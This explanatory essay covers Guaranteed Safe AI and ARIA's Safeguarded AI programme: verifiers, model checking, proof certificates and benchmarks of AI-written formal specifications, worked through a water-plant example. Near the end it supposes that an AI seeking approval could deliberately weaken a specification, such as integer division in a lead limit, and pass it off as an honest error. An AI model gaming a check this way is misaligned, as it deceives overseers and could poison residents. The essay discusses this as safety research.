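Suppose the city stores clean water in tanks, and changing to another source takes six hours. If the river becomes contaminated when the tanks hold eight hours of water, the AI can switch with two hours to spare. If they hold four, the tap water is still clean, but the city will run out of safe water in four hours whatever the AI does. Checking only the tap water would not distinguish these two states. The AI therefore has to keep at least six hours of water in the tanks at all times, which a verifier can easily check.

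Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate V from written descriptions and to choose recovery actions. When it steered a simulated car among obstacles, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. The best of five general-purpose models, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, reached the goal safely in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%. In a shopping task, an agent had to bring a cart's total under a $50 budget before checkout. The trained model and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts.

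The trained model overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions after which its recovery attempts failed. A failure rate of 18.8% is also nearly 1,900 times the plant's limit, so a learned estimate like this could at most support a proof, not replace one. The training requires a simulator that reliably detects whether harm occurred, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge in many areas.

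Like *From Refusal to Recovery*, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on recoverability. It answers Andrew Dickson's objection that guarantees will cover only short periods by describing an arrangement called black-box simplex, in which an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier checks a short way ahead, at least two steps, that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. It doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is safe all month. At the plant, the AI would be the advanced controller, and the standby could be a fixed program that follows the handbook. This arrangement greatly shortens each check, but someone still has to prove which states the program can recover from.

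### Harm after the deadline

A condition that ends after 30 days does not cover what happens on day 31. The AI could save money by using the last of the chlorine in hour 720, or by skipping a month's maintenance, and still satisfy the formula. The drafters can prevent this by also requiring the plant to be in a safe state at the deadline.

They can't require safety for ever, though. If even the best-run plant has some small, constant risk of disaster each hour, a disaster will happen eventually, and no state qualifies. A workable version calls the plant "recoverable" if the staff, following the handbook, could keep it running safely for another year with some stated probability. The extra condition is then:

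P≤0.00005 [ F=720 (not recoverable) ]

F=720 refers to hour 720 alone. If the drafters also lower the limit in the main formula to 0.00005, the two risks together stay within 1 in 10,000.

Residents who have already drunk arsenic can still develop cancer even if the plant is recoverable. Extending the model by 30 years to include these cancers would take about 263,000 more hourly steps. With an ε of 1 in 100,000, the model-error bound would guarantee only about a 7% probability that the result holds. Longer time steps would require fewer predictions, but each would have to cover a longer period.

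Counting exposures instead of illnesses avoids this, because toxicologists make the long-term prediction when they set the safe dose. This works for known poisons with measured effects, but not for delayed harm that nobody knows how to measure at the time, such as a gradual loss of the staff's ability to judge the AI's advice.

### Conditions that only inaction can meet

Each of these precautions rules out more plans, and together they can rule out all the useful ones. Suppose the lowest bound the verifier can prove on the risk of any single command is 1 in a million, and it adds these bounds up. A plan with 720 commands then has a bound of 720 in a million and fails, while a plan with 100 commands just passes. If the lowest provable bound is 1 in 5,000 per command, only a plan with no commands could pass.

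For some systems, this outcome is wasteful but safe. An AI that designs bridges harms nobody if it produces no designs. At the plant, even the empty plan fails, because doing nothing leaves the water untreated. Pandya and colleagues make the same point about a car, where an AI that refuses to steer as it approaches an obstacle at speed causes an accident.

The drafters can look for this problem before the AI starts work by checking whether at least one useful plan passes. PRISM has a type of query that checks whether any strategy meets several limits at once. At the plant, they could check whether some strategy supplies every district with a probability of at least 98% while keeping the risk of mass poisoning below 1 in 10,000. If none does, they have to relax a limit, improve the model or change the plant, perhaps just by installing a larger storage tank.

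### Whether the checking scales

Getting an answer at all may be the harder part. A model checker calculates the probability of reaching a bad state by going through the states of a model. A plant with 40 valves, each open or closed, has about a trillion combinations of valve settings, even without counting the possible states of the water.

Dalrymple addressed this problem with interval abstraction, which groups states into cells and bounds the chance of moving between them. Suppose the true chance that an hour of normal operation leads to a mass poisoning is 1 in 10 million, but coarse cells only narrow it to between 0.5 and 2 in 10 million. Over 720 hours, the upper bound gives a total of about 1.4 in 10,000, which is over the limit, so the verifier rejects a safe plan. If smaller cells narrow the hourly range to between 0.8 and 1.2 in 10 million, the total is at most about 0.9 in 10,000,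 which is within the limit, and the plan passes.

Using smaller cells takes much more computation. If the model tracks ten quantities and divides each into ten ranges, it has 10 billion cells. Halving the width of every range multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

Recent work improves parts of this calculation:

- *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) shows how a fixed deadline helps. The calculation of upper and lower limits ends after a finite number of rounds, whereas without a deadline someone has to decide how much accuracy is enough.
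- *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves interval bounds for causal abstractions. It also proves that the worst case used in the calculation belongs to a model consistent with the abstraction, so the verifier isn't guarding against a combination of probabilities that the abstraction excludes.
- *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) merges groups of states while preserving the probability of reaching a goal, and formalises the method in the proof assistant Isabelle. In its example, the aim is to show that a program has more than a 15% chance of a bad outcome. The likeliest single path to that outcome has a probability of only 12.5%, but after merging two states, one path has a probability of about 16.7%, which settles the question. A verifier could use this to reject bad plans cheaply, though approving a plan requires an upper limit instead.

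These advances in method don't show that a verifier could check a whole city's water supply. Dalrymple doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He hopes that capable AI will find the proofs, an idea he called the model-checking feasibility hypothesis in 2022. A separate, trusted program would check whatever the AI found, so the AI would affect only how long the search takes. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

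The proofs needn't go through the states one by one. Dalrymple's list mentions certificates called reach-avoid supermartingales. For safety, the idea is to find a function that gives each state a danger score of 0 or more, such that:

- the starting state scores 1
- every state with a mass poisoning scores at least 10,000
- from any other state, the average score an hour later is no higher than the score now

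The chance of ever reaching a mass poisoning is then at most 1 in 10,000, for the same reason that a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever holding £10,000. A neural network can supply the scores, even if nobody understands how it computes them. The verifier still has to show that the third property holds in every state under every model in the credal set, but it no longer has to follow any trajectory for 720 hours.

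In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann calls learned certificates a promising alternative where direct proofs may be intractable, such as a proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Ammann, who now directs the programme, acknowledges that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, but expects AI to change this. Dalrymple had already told ARIA in November 2025 that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work, because he expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

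It will take longer to find out whether the approach scales to physical systems. According to ARIA's programme update, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's applications now focus mainly on cybersecurity instead of physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Ammann still lists water and wastewater operations among the possible later uses. Success with software would be good evidence that AI can find very large proofs, but much weaker evidence that the approach would work for the plant, because finding a proof faster doesn't change the model-error bound.

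## Using AI to write the specification and its scientific basis

Even if AI finds proofs quickly, someone still has to write the world model and the condition, which is an enormous amount of work for a whole city. The drafters need equations for the river, the pipes and the residents' organs, a safe dose for every toxin, and a bridging relation for each high-level word. In Dalrymple's plan, as Kolly and Segerie explain it, language models would go through about two million scientific papers and turn the useful parts into a formal model, which people would check line by line. Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

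### One turn of the loop

The plan divides the work among several AI systems. "Modellers" propose pieces of the world model. "Elicitors" help people express their wishes as formal conditions in the model's terms. Other systems look for extreme situations that satisfy every condition but would leave people unhappy. Human reviewers accept each proposal or send it back.

At the plant, one turn of this loop might go as follows:

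1. A modeller notices that the model leaves out nitrate, which rain washes off fertilised fields into the river. It proposes equations for how much nitrate reaches the river after a storm and what nitrate does in the body. (In young babies, it can stop the blood from carrying enough oxygen.) A hydrologist reviews the first part and a paediatrician the second.
2. An elicitor asks the city's health officials what they want. They reply that nobody should fall ill from nitrate. It proposes a limit of 100 milligrams per litre at every tap, which healthy adults tolerate.
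3. A third AI searches for months that meet this limit but that the officials would reject. It finds one in which a storm raises the level to 95 milligrams. The adults stay well, but bottle-fed babies fall ill.
4. The officials reject the limit. The elicitor proposes 50 milligrams instead, and they accept.

A version-control system, like those that programmers use, would record each change, the discussion about it and who approved it. It would also help the drafters update conditions they wrote earlier when a modeller's new concept requires it.

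The search in step 3 succeeds only because the modeller included babies in step 1. If the equations had covered only adults, every month below 100 milligrams would have looked harmless. An omission from the model can therefore hide a mistake in the condition, and having more AI systems search the same model would not reveal it.

### ARIA's programme from 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme turned this loop into a research plan. He thought the world was too complicated for anyone to write a fixed ontology, or list of the things in it, by hand in advance, so he wanted a "meta-ontology", a common language in which experts and AI "copilots" could define whatever their subject needs. Differential equations are one example, since they can describe how any quantity changes without specifying which quantities exist. Teams of people would audit the resulting models,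 because every guarantee would depend on those models.

ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop the AI. The organisation's systems would have extracted data from spreadsheets and charts, derived mathematical models from scientific papers, and discussed parts of the model with experts.

According to the thesis, a suitable first application needs a solid scientific consensus about how the system works, good measurements, and behaviour that stays predictable despite tiny differences in the starting conditions. Ideally, the only difficulty would be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". A water plant meets these criteria fairly well.

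| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages and tools for world models and specifications | Define the languages, then build the software | Continuing, with a larger budget |
| AI to write models and find proofs | £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | AI that runs physical systems or advises on them | No second round for physical systems; eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million |

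Dalrymple cancelled the AI work because he expected general models to do much of the same job, and told ARIA that he would more likely than not have selected no team. The applications were redirected for a different reason. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That aim depended partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

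Both decisions are reasonable, but they mean the programme will produce less evidence about the bridging problem. The cancelled work would have tested whether AI can help experts write world models of physical systems. A firewall specification mostly describes which messages the software may pass on, so it needs no definition of "poisoned".

The work on language and tools continues. ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, which together are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. At least seven had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. In the second version of the thesis, Ammann still wants tools that help people state their goals, write models with AI, and find hidden assumptions. Her reason is that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

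Results from the original applications are preliminary. Nine teams received funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA highlights one team, led by the start-up HASH, which interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains. The team built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, identified promising uses, and is now working with companies to develop and test them. The interviews suggest how much human effort it takes to find out what a model should contain, but they do not show whether AI could have written the model.

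### How often AI writes the right condition

AI is already good at writing software to meet a specification someone else has supplied, but writing the specification itself has proved harder. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

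*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,403 short programs from programming contests. Each model received a problem in ordinary language and a program that might not solve it, and had to write a formal condition for the program to meet. A verifier then checked the program against the condition. A faithful condition should make the check fail for each of the 903 faulty programs.

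Each model wrote a faithful condition, as judged by the researchers' test, for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the verifier accepted the faulty program. In 111 of those, the model had written the program's mistake into the condition, and in the other 74 the condition was too weak to reveal it. The other failures were less dangerous because the verifier either could not read the condition or rejected the program for the wrong reason.

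GPT-5.5 wrote conditions that the verifier could read for 81% of the faulty programs, compared with 54% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, but the two models wrote faithful conditions at nearly the same rate (26% and 25%). This comparison may understate GPT-5.5's ability, since a third of its conditions did not fit any of the test's categories, often because they were so complex. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

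Studies of mathematics use Lean, a program that checks formal statements and proofs. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models translate material from 103 graduate textbooks into Lean. With the best method, Lean accepted 28.5% of the definitions, but only 16.7% were also faithful, so about two in five of the accepted definitions meant something different from the original. On about 700 items that depended on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best success rate was 2.6%. That is a bad sign for translating "poisoned", which depends on definitions of dose, organ, injury and resident. However, the models were open-weight and far behind the best current ones, and another AI judged whether the translations were faithful. In a pilot for *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), a leading system changed the meaning in 19% of its translations.

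The closest test of whether AI can write a world model uses TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports on 25 open-weight models that each wrote specifications from 26 descriptions. With the best prompting method, 8.6% of the specifications passed a model checker. Passing shows only that a specification runs and has the properties someone chose to check, so the share that describe the right system could be lower.

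### A limit that allows a hundred times too much lead

Some mismatches are easy to miss. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes an AI translating a false mathematical claim that assumes 3^x = 5. The AI declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the formal statement was true even though the original claim was false.

The same mistake could be lethal at the plant. The officials ask that lead at every tap stay at or below 0.01 milligrams per litre. An AI translates this as "lead divided by water is at most 0.01", but it declares both quantities as whole numbers. Lean drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so 5 milligrams in 100 litres comes out as 0 and meets the limit, although the true concentration is 0.05.

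| Lead in 100 litres | True concentration (mg/l) | Concentration in the formula | What the officials meant | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 0.01 | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 5 mg | 0.05 | 0 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 99 mg | 0.99 | 0 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 100 mg | 1 | 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The condition therefore allows nearly a hundred times the intended limit, so a verifier could correctly prove that a plan satisfies it even though the plan could poison children.

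Automatic checks may not catch this. Lean accepts the formula because it is grammatical, and *Sage* (2026) notes that such checks also miss dropped constraints and empty placeholders. The drafters could ask another AI to translate the formula back into English, but it might well return "lead stays at or below 0.01 milligrams per litre", which is what the officials asked for. *FormalRx* (2026), which sorts translation errors into 28 categories, warns that translating back can hide them this way.

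A better method is to formalise the English version again and have a program test whether the two formulas are equivalent. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. But the test misses any mistake that the AI makes both times.

An official who cannot read Lean can ask whether the condition allows 5 milligrams of lead in 100 litres, and the wrong answer reveals the mistake. Finding it early matters because other people may build on the faulty definition. *The Faithfulness Gap* makes this point about shared libraries of mathematics, where later proofs can rely on a statement that does not mean what was intended. At the plant, conditions for schools and hospitals might all reuse the same definition of safe water.

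### What the proofs of 2026 change

Finding proofs is rapidly becoming less of an obstacle. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a task, along with a version for the proof assistant Lean, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had published results on ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

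Proofs are also becoming cheap. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems and had every solution formally verified. The success rate was 3%, so each solution cost about $10,000. By comparison, verifying seL4, a small operating-system core with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years before AI could help.

This progress depends on Lean's ability to reject bad proofs automatically, which lets an AI try thousands and keep one that works. No program can reliably reject a statement that fails to capture what people meant, because it would need an exact record of that meaning, and such a record would already be the specification. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) likewise notes that a proof assistant checks a proof against the encoded statement, not its informal meaning.

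Even in mathematics, a problem's wording can leave its meaning unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how AI solved one such problem. The AI first proved one version, but nobody was sure that Paul Erdős had intended that one. After people on a forum identified the intended version, GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to cover it. A misreading in mathematics takes a few days of discussion to resolve, but people might discover a misreading of the plant's specification only after drinking the water.

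A statement about the physical world can also be clear but false. No proof can establish how much lead the city's old pipes release, so someone has to measure it.

When proofs are easy to produce, they can help check formal statements by comparing independent versions. Two AI systems could formalise the lead limit separately, and a prover could look for a month that one version allows and the other forbids. If only one system had used whole numbers, the search would soon find the example of 5 milligrams of lead in 100 litres of water, and the officials could say which verdict they wanted. The search would not reveal a mistake that both systems had made.

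### Whether people can check what they could not have written

People regularly approve things they could not have produced. Programmers review code in small pieces, and few of them understand the whole program. Dalrymple's thesis compares discussions about parts of the world model to code review, and Kolly and Segerie describe building the model from patches small enough for one expert to fully understand. Scientific principles are compact, so an engineer who could never have discovered the equations for water flow can still read them and test them against measurements. Reviewers can leave the proofs to a checker and focus on the model and the condition.

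The amount of review may be manageable. If the city's model took 100,000 patches and an expert needed half an hour for each, the review would take about 28 person-years, roughly as much work as verifying seL4. Errors are a bigger problem. If 19% of the patches had the wrong meaning, as in the pilot for *The Faithfulness Gap*, and reviewers caught 95% of those, 950 faulty patches would remain. Better AI should reduce that number, but even one faulty patch is enough if an optimiser can exploit it.

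Reviewing patches separately also misses errors in how they fit together. One expert may approve a patch that defines "resident" as anyone registered in the city, and another may approve one that defines it as anyone physically present. Each definition is sensible, but a condition that combines them could leave out commuters. Someone has to review the connections, but no single expert knows enough about all the subjects.

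Many reviewers may be unable to read the language the specification is written in. Dalrymple wanted to use infra-Bayesianism to handle Knightian uncertainty. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, who works on this mathematics, claimed that only three people in the world fully understood her main series of posts on it. Software can hide much of the mathematics from a toxicologist, and Kolly and Segerie point to AlgebraicJulia, which tries to make similarly abstract mathematics usable by non-mathematicians. But the toxicologist then has to trust that what the software displays matches the underlying formula.

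A more serious objection is that the AI may not be trying to help. An AI that wanted approval for a cheap plan could deliberately choose whole numbers for the lead limit, which would look like an ordinary mistake. Ammann's thesis assumes that AI can speed up the work "without needing to be blindly trusted", but lists as an open question how much AI can help if it is not aligned and reliable. The proof checker catches only invalid proofs, and weakening the condition to be proved is often easier than forging a proof.

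The drafters can make this harder by settling the condition before any AI proposes a plan, and by using different AI systems to write it and attack it. Wang and colleagues tried a milder form of separation, in which the models worked out what the problem required before looking at the program. This raised the number of faithful conditions only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Adding rounds of feedback from the verifier and an AI judge raised the number to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the feedback. The researchers suggest that repeated revision can move a condition towards the faulty program.

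ARIA also plans to test specifications by attacking the finished product. Its cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent red team to attack it, and one to review the results. ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete even if the proof is correct. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter by Ammann, says that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". A red team can safely break a firewall many times, but it can't test a definition of poisoning the same way, because that would mean poisoning people.

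The nearest substitute is to test the definition on cases whose answers people already know. The drafters could enter the records from Flint, along with ordinary months from other cities, and check that the condition forbids what happened in Flint and allows the ordinary months. They could also keep some cases hidden from the AI that writes the condition. Judging a described month takes far less skill than writing the formula, so many more people can take part in the review.

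Given enough time, experts could have written nearly all of the plant's model themselves, and they can recognize a wrong answer. But if an AI proposed an equation for how its own messages affect citizens' trust in their government, political scientists could understand every symbol and still disagree about whether the equation was correct.
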